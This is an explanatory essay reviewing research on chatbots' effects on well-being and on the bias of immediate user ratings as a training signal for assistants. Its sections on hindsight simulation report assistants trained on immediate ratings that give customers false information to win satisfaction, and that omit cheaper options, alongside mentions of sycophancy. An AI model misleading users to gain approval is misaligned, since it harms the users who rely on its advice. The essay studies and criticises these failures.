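OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They compared the groups on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

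The updated version of the paper reports no significant effect of any of these conditions, although the conversations differed. An engaging voice, for instance, had no detectable effect on loneliness. With about 330 people for each type of voice or text, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.2 standard deviations or more. The trial could have missed an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction in the three-week trial. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results can't show whether using one at all made people more or less lonely.

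Participants who used the chatbot more had worse results on all four measures, whichever version they had. They chose how much to use it, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse results. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, for example. To test whether heavy use has an effect, researchers would have to pick a random half of the participants and either encourage them to use the chatbot more or limit their use.

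*Living with AI Companions* (2026) has the same difficulty over a longer period. It studied users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being about a year later, which it linked to less contact with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing people, but the comparison was still not randomised.

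The association between heavy use and poor well-being is a warning for companies, even without proof that one causes the other. A company that counts hours of use as evidence of benefit may be giving the most weight to its loneliest users.

### Ratings that rise with repetition

Ratings don't always fall as the novelty wears off. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to an assistant about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the assistant had no personal information, another remembered the earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

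In all three groups, people found the assistant more useful and more competent each day, and felt closer to it. Usefulness ratings rose from the first day to the fifth by about half of the typical day-to-day variation in a person's ratings. Personalisation made no detectable difference to any of these ratings. The same assistant can therefore get a better rating from an experienced user than from a new one. If a company compared ratings from a new version's first users with those from an old version's regular users, the result would partly reflect the users' experience as well as any difference between the versions.

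Akbulut and colleagues did not measure whether people's relationships improved, so the rise may be justified. People may also have learned to ask better questions or simply got used to the assistant. The team analysed only people who completed all five sessions and passed at least one attention check. About 10% of those who started dropped out, and these people may have found the assistant less useful.

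The trial also shows that self-reports can differ from behaviour. People in all three groups described their conversations as similarly deep and intimate, but the number of pieces of personal information in their messages grew faster with the assistant that remembered. By the average session, people had shared 3.3 pieces with it and 3.0 with the version without personal information, an overall difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, a company that wanted to know how much its users disclose would do better to count disclosures in their messages than to rely on self-reports.

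After the five days, people who had used the version with memory or the one without personal information had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. Those whose assistant had the questionnaire profile did not show the same decline. The trial had no control group without conversations, so part of the change might have come from thinking about relationship problems for a week. The decline is still in the same direction as the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues.

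### Later answers are still answers

Most of the later results in these trials, including the depression and loneliness scores, are also self-reports. Any relief has had time to fade by then, but participants are still answering to researchers, which may affect what they report.

A sycophantic assistant may change how people rate their friendships, just as therapy can change how clients use a symptom scale. People may then report worse friendships even if their friends behave as before. A researcher could check this by asking the friends or recording whether participants still call them. The goodbye test and the count of personal details are among the few measures of behaviour in these trials, and both concern only people's relationship with the assistant.

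The effects are also small. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use an assistant. That is true if the effects last and also occur in ordinary use, but three weeks of assigned conversations can't show whether they do. Serious harm to a few people can also be missed when results are averaged, and these trials mostly recruited from the general population, not from people in crisis.

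### Chatbots built for therapy

General-purpose assistants might fail to improve well-being because nobody designed them for it. Chatbots built for therapy are a better test of whether conversation with a machine can bring lasting benefit, and researchers have reported large improvements with several of them. The size of the improvement depends heavily on what the researchers compared the chatbot with.

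*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by Slingshot AI, which develops such a chatbot. The pilot followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79. These are large average changes, but the researchers classed 57% of participants as not responding. There was also no control group, so, as with the *Consumer Reports* survey, we can't tell how many people would have improved anyway.

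One result of the pilot does favour early ratings. People who reported a good working alliance with the chatbot early on tended to have better outcomes, as clients of human therapists do. However, the pilot can't rule out early improvement as the explanation for this link.

The best-known randomised trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* that 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either received Therabot or went on a waiting list. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Therabot was the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial.

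The waiting list deals with the main weakness of Slingshot's pilot, because people in both groups had the same chance of recovering on their own, but it doesn't control for expectations. Participants knew whether they were getting treatment, so hope and the wish to be a good patient could have lowered the symptoms that the Therabot group reported. Luettgau's trial suggests a stricter comparison, in which the control group talks to an ordinary chatbot for the same amount of time. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Michael Heinz, who led the trial report, called the results very promising but said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health without supervision.

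Results pooled across trials are more modest. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than control conditions did, across ten studies with 1,301 people. This effect varied a good deal between studies. The chatbots had no detectable effect on anxiety in eight studies with 1,161 people. The anxiety analysis used scores from the end of treatment, when users still feel grateful and hopeful, so it can't show what happened months later.

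*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, November 2026) reported that giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a year. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) likewise reported no benefit for women around the time of birth. An average over everyone offered a chatbot includes those who hardly opened it, but it is still the right figure for a health service deciding whether to offer one. Ratings from the mothers who kept using the chatbot could not have provided that figure, because they would have left out everyone who stopped.

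## Alternatives to the immediate rating and how they have fared

Developers can replace the immediate rating with a different signal, such as a rating that users give once they know the result, or they can keep it and reduce its bias by asking for it differently. Researchers have tested several of these methods, some in medicine long before AI assistants existed. Most of the methods correct one kind of error but leave others in place.

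### Showing raters the consequences

Liang and colleagues pointed out that an assistant's words can inflate a user's expectations, and they turned hindsight feedback into a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). Raters judge the assistant's advice after seeing a language model's simulation of its consequences. The method uses simulation because real consequences take time and may hurt people.

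RLHS was tested on three simulated advice services: a shop, a restaurant guide and an online course catalogue. The shop offered three products and worked like the one in the *Machine Bullshit* experiment, where only the assistant could see which products had the feature a customer needed.

Llama-3.1-70B simulated a customer who talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy and chose the shop with the better service. For ordinary RLHF, the customer made this choice right after the conversations, while for RLHS the customer first learned whether the purchased product met the requirement. The team collected 10,000 such choices for each service and used them to train small Llama models.

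The team measured what the customer actually gained with a score called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1. When the team trained Llama-2-7B on immediate choices, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. When the team trained it with hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. The restaurant and course services showed the same pattern.

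The team then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each person used one version in one shopping scenario, picked questions from a menu, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate choices | Trained on choices with hindsight |
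|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two versions' first ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test that relied on them would have missed a large difference in true utility. Users can also judge an assistant better once it stops giving them false information: their first ratings correlated with true utility for the version trained with hindsight, but not for the other one.

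However, the shop is an easy case, because a single fact determined whether a purchase was suitable and participants were shopping for an assigned requirement. The method also had only a small effect on sycophancy outside the shop. On a test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, where lower scores are better, the untrained model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate choices 0.700 and the version trained with hindsight 0.667.

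### When the simulated future is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't earn a better rating by influencing those errors. In one test, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small model they were training, which predicted outcomes less accurately. True utility still rose to 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

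This argument covers manipulation but not consistent mistakes. Suppose confronting a friend repairs the friendship 30% of the time and waiting a week repairs it 50% of the time. A simulator is right about waiting but predicts that confronting works 70% of the time. Raters who see its simulated futures will honestly prefer the advice to confront the friend, and training will make the assistant give that advice more often. Simulating more futures won't help, because the simulator will keep making the same mistake.

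Personal advice also makes it hard to keep the simulation independent of the conversation. In the shop, the simulator doesn't need to read the chat, because whether a product has an 8K screen doesn't depend on what the assistant said. But to predict how a quarrel will end, a simulator needs details that only the conversation contains. If the simulator reads the conversation, the assistant can influence its prediction much as it influences the user's.

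The outcome shown to raters can also be accurate but incomplete. In one of the team's examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it, found that it had adjustable racks and had no reason to complain. True utility was 0.81 instead of 1. Showing raters the features of every option would expose the omission, but real customers rarely have that much information.

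Seeing further ahead helps in theory. Liang and colleagues proved that if a rater sees the results for $N$ further periods, the part they miss can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is how much each period counts relative to the one before, and $r_{\max}-r_{\min}$ is how much one period's result can vary. If each period is a week that counts 10% less than the one before, and a week's result can vary by one point, the limit is 9 points for $N=0$, about 1.1 points for 20 weeks and 0.05 points for 50. The proof assumes that raters see what really happens, so it supports waiting for real outcomes more than it supports simulating them.

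The simulated people can also be unrealistic. In each of the ten scenarios tested, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people, but so few scenarios are still consistent with a true agreement rate of about 75%.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) simulates the user's reactions in more detail than earlier work. It trains simulated users on records of real conversations, and after each turn these users produce private thoughts and a numerical rating. As a training reward, the ratings worked as well as those of a separate AI judge and took less than half the computing. But they predict what a user thinks during the conversation, so they simulate the immediate rating rather than a judgment made in hindsight.

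### Asking again later

The simplest way to get real hindsight is to ask users later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks after a conversation, for example about regret or progress towards a goal. Companies would first use the answers only to evaluate the assistant, then train on them once they had checked that the answers measure something real. In 2025, OpenAI similarly promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

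Anderson and colleagues don't test the proposal, but other trials show how answers change over time. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people set goals with a chatbot or a written questionnaire, or were in a control group. Right afterwards, they rated how likely they were to recommend the experience, and the average was 6.83 for the chatbot, 5.47 for the questionnaire and 4.73 for the control group. Over the next two weeks, the chatbot's lead over the control group shrank from 0.86 to 0.32 standard deviations.

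The chatbot also made people feel more accountable for their goals than the questionnaire did, but the difference had almost disappeared after two weeks. A company that asked only right after the conversation would have overestimated how much better the chatbot was. However, the later answers did not reverse the result, and the study found that AI-assisted goal setting improved people's progress. A later drop in ratings therefore doesn't prove that a conversation had no lasting benefit.

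Asking users about regret may also fail to distinguish between two versions of an assistant. In their five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they regretted the information they had shared or the decisions they had made. Participants whose assistant had memory or a personal profile reported no more regret than the others. Either personalisation did no harm that people could notice, or the harm had not yet appeared.

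### Forecasts by experienced advisers

A company that can't wait for outcomes could ask experienced people to predict them. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 161 people who worked in jobs such as teaching, counselling and human resources. The participants read requests for advice from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and ranked four unlabelled replies to each, two from Reddit users and one each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They ranked the replies first by overall effectiveness and then by how much each would benefit the requester over the following months.

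Changing the question made some difference. The raters placed GPT-4o and GPT-5 about level for overall effectiveness and GPT-4o slightly ahead for long-term benefit, though that gap could be due to chance. Both models' lead over the Reddit comments was wider for long-term benefit. In a second study, 49 raters compared replies that an AI had edited. An edited Reddit comment did best for overall effectiveness, but an edited GPT-4o reply did best for long-term benefit.

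These results show that raters answer the two questions differently, but not that they can predict long-term benefit. Nobody checked whether the people who had asked for advice later benefited. The question about long-term benefit always came second, so raters may have taken it as a hint to change their ranking. To answer it, they also had to imagine that the person followed the advice consistently for months, which many people don't do.

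Even professionals who know the person can forecast badly. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which therapists predicted that three of their 550 patients would get worse, and 40 did. A developer could find out whether any experts do better by collecting their forecasts and then following up with some of the people who had asked for advice. Without that check, an expert's forecast is another immediate rating, though the expert has less reason to be swayed by flattery.

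### Records of what people do

Researchers can detect an effect from what people do, without asking for their opinion. Examples are the decision to keep or return a product in Liang's study and the goodbye test in Kirk's trial. These measures avoid bias from politeness, but researchers still have to interpret them.

In the experiment behind *Directional AI Advice* (2026), some patients were given access to a chatbot until just after their visit to a doctor. Medical records showed that months later, they were seeing doctors about as often as patients who had not been given access, but their visits were 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a diagnostic test. A satisfaction survey would have missed this difference, but the records alone don't show whether the extra tests found illnesses or wasted time and money.

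Other behavioural signals, such as the user's next message, arrive within seconds. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses these follow-up messages to find what went wrong in an answer. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a paragraph and complains. The method shows the model the complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its original answer. Words that become less likely probably contributed to the mistake, so training discourages them. The researchers call this hindsight, although the user replies before knowing how the answer worked out.

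### Changing how people ask

Some biases come from the survey itself, so a company can reduce them without waiting for outcomes. It can, for example, have someone independent collect the ratings. Desborough, Butters and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Does it matter whether the recipient of patient questionnaires in general practice*, which studied patients who had just started a long-term medicine at an English doctors' practice. A week after the appointment, a random half received a questionnaire to return to the practice, and the others received one to return to an independent researcher.

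Patients reported almost the same satisfaction with the consultation whether they replied to the practice (112.8 out of 147) or to the researcher (113.2). But only 4% of those who replied to the practice said they had changed their dose, compared with 13% of those who replied to the researcher. Patients who replied to the practice also reported more practical difficulties, such as opening lids, perhaps to excuse missed doses. These differences were secondary results, and only 47% of patients replied. They suggest that using a separate person to collect answers matters more when people are admitting something about themselves than when they are rating a service, at least in paper questionnaires.

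The politeness experiments found the largest bias when people faced the person whose work they were judging, and hospital surveys give this some support. *Evaluation of patient satisfaction of an outpatient gastroscopy service* cites earlier research in which endoscopy patients gave higher scores on site than by post. In its own survey, patients rated the staff's manner lower by telephone than on site, but rated the waiting time for an appointment higher. Distance may have made them franker about the staff, and their annoyance about the wait may have faded by the time of the call.

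A higher score isn't always more biased. *Real-time Patient Experience Surveys Lead to Better Scores* compared a survey that researchers handed to patients with the institution's standard survey, and found higher scores on the one handed out. Patients may have been more polite in person, but the handed-out survey may also have reached contented people who would have ignored the standard one.

Sampling addresses that second possibility. A company can ask randomly chosen users for feedback and remind those who don't reply, instead of waiting for volunteers. Barron, West and colleagues (2014), in *It takes patience and persistence to get negative feedback about patients' experiences*, compared early and late replies to an English survey of almost 70,000 hospital patients. As the title indicates, the survey would have missed criticism if it had stopped at the first replies. Thumbs data may be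 biased the other way, since annoyed users may be more likely to click. A company can't tell which way its own data are biased without following up with users who don't respond.

Random sampling can also be biased by how people are selected. According to *Evaluating Primary Health Care Performance from User Perspective in China*, interviewers at clinics usually approach the next patient who leaves, which over-represents patients with long consultations. Choosing the next patient who *enters* removes this bias. Similarly, an assistant that asks for a rating after randomly chosen messages over-represents long conversations. If 90 conversations have four messages each and ten have 100, about 74% of the requests will go to the ten long ones. The company can avoid this by selecting conversations when they begin.

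The wording of survey questions also affects measured satisfaction. *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys* reports an experiment with more than 2,200 patients in Nigeria. Satisfaction was 95% when patients were asked to agree or disagree with favourable statements about their care, and 87% when the statements were unfavourable. Some people tend to agree with whatever they hear, so the true figure probably lies in between. Writing for the World Bank, the researchers advise against using only positive statements and against judging quality by satisfaction alone.

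None of these remedies shows what would have happened without the assistant, which requires a control group. The choice of control group also matters, as Luettgau's trial showed with its group that talked to GPT-4o about hobbies. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 62% of people who used a chatbot designed to change painful beliefs reported a sudden insight, compared with 19% of a control group that only filled in surveys. The difference persisted a week later, at 56% and 23% among those who replied. A control group that chatted about something else would show how much of the effect came from the chatbot's method and how much from having a conversation at all.

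### Outcome monitoring in psychotherapy

Psychotherapy has the longest experience of replacing a single judgment with repeated measurement. In routine outcome monitoring, the therapist sees the client's symptom scores throughout treatment. More advanced systems compare each client's progress with the usual progress of earlier clients and warn the therapist when the client is doing much worse than expected. Some also suggest what to check, such as whether the client still trusts the therapist.

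Such a warning could help, since the therapists expected only three patients to get worse and 40 did. In the largest meta-analysis, by de Jong and colleagues, monitoring improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations across 58 studies. A randomly chosen client with monitoring would do better than one without it about 54% of the time. The effect was 0.17 for clients not progressing as expected, and monitoring also modestly reduced dropout.

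An earlier review was less favourable. Cochrane's *Using patient-reported outcome measures to monitor progress among adults* combined 12 trials with 3,696 people and found a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Its margin of error extends to 0.16, so the two reviews don't contradict each other. Both suggest that any benefit is small. The evidence is also weak, because most trials measured success with the same questionnaire that therapists were monitoring. Clients who see that a score matters may report better scores without feeling better.

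Collecting the answers isn't enough. *Depression follow-up monitoring with the PHQ-9* describes a trial of a standard depression questionnaire in 141 general practices in England and Wales. Monitored patients had no fewer symptoms after 12 weeks, though their quality of life was better after 26. Only 41% of them had a follow-up score in their records, so many doctors had no new score to act on. De Jong and colleagues also cite research suggesting that warnings can demoralise therapists who receive no guidance on how to respond.

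*Effectiveness of a Novel Web-Based Intervention to Enhance Therapeutic Relationships* reports a randomized trial in which some therapy clients used an online monitoring system that worked independently of their therapists. The system didn't reduce distress any more than therapy alone, and the clients who used it came to see their relationship with their therapist as somewhat less genuine. The main analysis included only 166 of the 475 people who enrolled, so it might have missed a benefit.

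An AI company could copy the most useful part of this system, the comparison with an expected course. If a user who has agreed to monitoring grows steadily more distressed while praising every conversation, the questionnaire would reveal a problem that doesn't show in the ratings. The company would still need a tested way to respond to that problem, because the therapy trials give little reason to expect that asking the questions will help by itself.

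### The objection from autonomy

All these alternatives allow someone to conclude that an answer was bad for a user who liked it. One objection is that users should decide this for themselves. A woman whose mother is dying may know that a comforting answer is too hopeful and want it anyway. If a company trains its assistant to be blunter because blunt answers lead to higher well-being scores, the company replaces her idea of what is good for her with its own.

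*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) supports AI that promotes human flourishing but warns against "technocratic imposition", in which someone other than the user sets the goals. It contrasts this with "consented guidance", in which users authorise an assistant to hold them to their own deeper goals. On this view, a smoker authorises the assistant to reject excuses by asking for help with quitting, but not by asking for a lighter.

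*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that the companies behind assistants should owe users a legal fiduciary duty, as a lawyer does to a client, and so have to put users' interests above keeping users engaged. The assistant would advise users but leave decisions to them. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks along with them and a "coach" that challenges them. Users could overrule any of the three.

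Letting users choose in this way protects their autonomy but may not solve the original problem. When Kumar and colleagues asked 148 students which chatbot they would want for a personal problem, only a minority chose the coach. People who enjoy flattery most may be the least likely to switch it off. Anderson and colleagues concede that the default setting and the names of the modes will steer users, so offering a choice doesn't make a company neutral.

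A company that trains on immediate ratings is also choosing between a user's opinions, because it counts the one at the moment of the click more than the one a week later. The objection is much stronger for the daughter in the example, who knows what she is choosing, than for Liang's shoppers. They liked the service because they had received false information, and they lowered their own ratings when they found out, so using the second rating respected their judgement better than using the first.

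One alternative is to ask users later, when they know more, whether they endorse the exchange. These later reports have three weaknesses. The first is that someone who has had fifty conversations since then may remember little of the one they are asked about. Showing them the transcript would help, but it would also expose them again to whatever persuaded them the first time.

Dropout is harder to correct. Suppose 40% of users answer the follow-up and 80% of them endorse their conversation. The true share among all users could be anywhere from 32%, if none of the others would have endorsed theirs, to 92%, if all of them would have. Reminders and payment can narrow this range, but statistical corrections depend on assumptions about the users who didn't answer.

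The assistant may also have changed what the person wants. One explanation *Directional AI Advice* considers for the extra tests is that a single use of the chatbot lastingly changed what patients asked their doctors for. Those patients might sincerely endorse the chatbot's advice because it changed their own views on testing. A company could record people's goals before the conversation and later ask about progress towards them. This would guard against the assistant's influence on the goals, but it would also penalize a conversation that gave someone a good reason to change their mind.

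### Cost, privacy and tracing an outcome to a conversation

A thumbs-up rates a particular answer, but a better mood in March could come from a conversation in February, a new job or the weather. Random assignment solves this problem for groups. If a company gives two versions of an assistant to randomly chosen users for a month, other influences balance out on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, it needs follow-up answers from about 390 users of each version, or about 6,300 for a difference of 0.05. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run either study.

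The same data are nearly useless for judging a single conversation. If one version improves well-being by 0.05 standard deviations more than another, someone who knew only a user's later well-being could correctly guess which version the user had about 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Delayed outcomes are therefore practical for deciding which version to release, but they are a poor source of the labels for individual answers that training usually needs.

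Anderson and colleagues describe three alternatives to immediate ratings. The one that requires the fewest resources is to score each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping a user tolerate uncertainty. Suppose a user asks every few days whether a date who has stopped replying is still interested. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply each time, but after several weeks it keeps the user from facing the likelihood that the date has lost interest. The reply would lose points for tolerating uncertainty from the start. Researchers would first have to show that such scores predict real outcomes.

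The second way takes more work, because the developer has to follow up enough conversations to train a model that predicts the eventual outcome from a conversation in progress. The assistant is then rewarded when the prediction improves. If $\Phi_t$ is the prediction after turn $t$, the extra reward for the next turn is $\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t$. These rewards help the assistant learn faster. With the final prediction set to zero, they add up to the same total however the conversation goes, so they don't change which conversation scores best, even if the predictions are poor.

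That guarantee holds only while the developer also rewards the real outcome at the end. A company that rewarded only the predictions to save money would again be optimising an imperfect model, with the same risk of over-optimisation as with a preference model. The most expensive method compares whole conversations by how they turned out, so it needs no predictions, but it requires a follow-up for every conversation it uses.

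Follow-ups also require a company to keep a link between a person and a private conversation, then ask how things turned out with, for example, their marriage or illness. Anderson and colleagues answer that companies should collect as little as possible and only from volunteers. But volunteers may differ from other users, so protecting privacy this way can make the sample less representative. Researchers running clinical trials face the same conflict and manage it by paying a limited number of people who know what they have agreed to. A company could do this before each major release while leaving everyone else's conversations alone.
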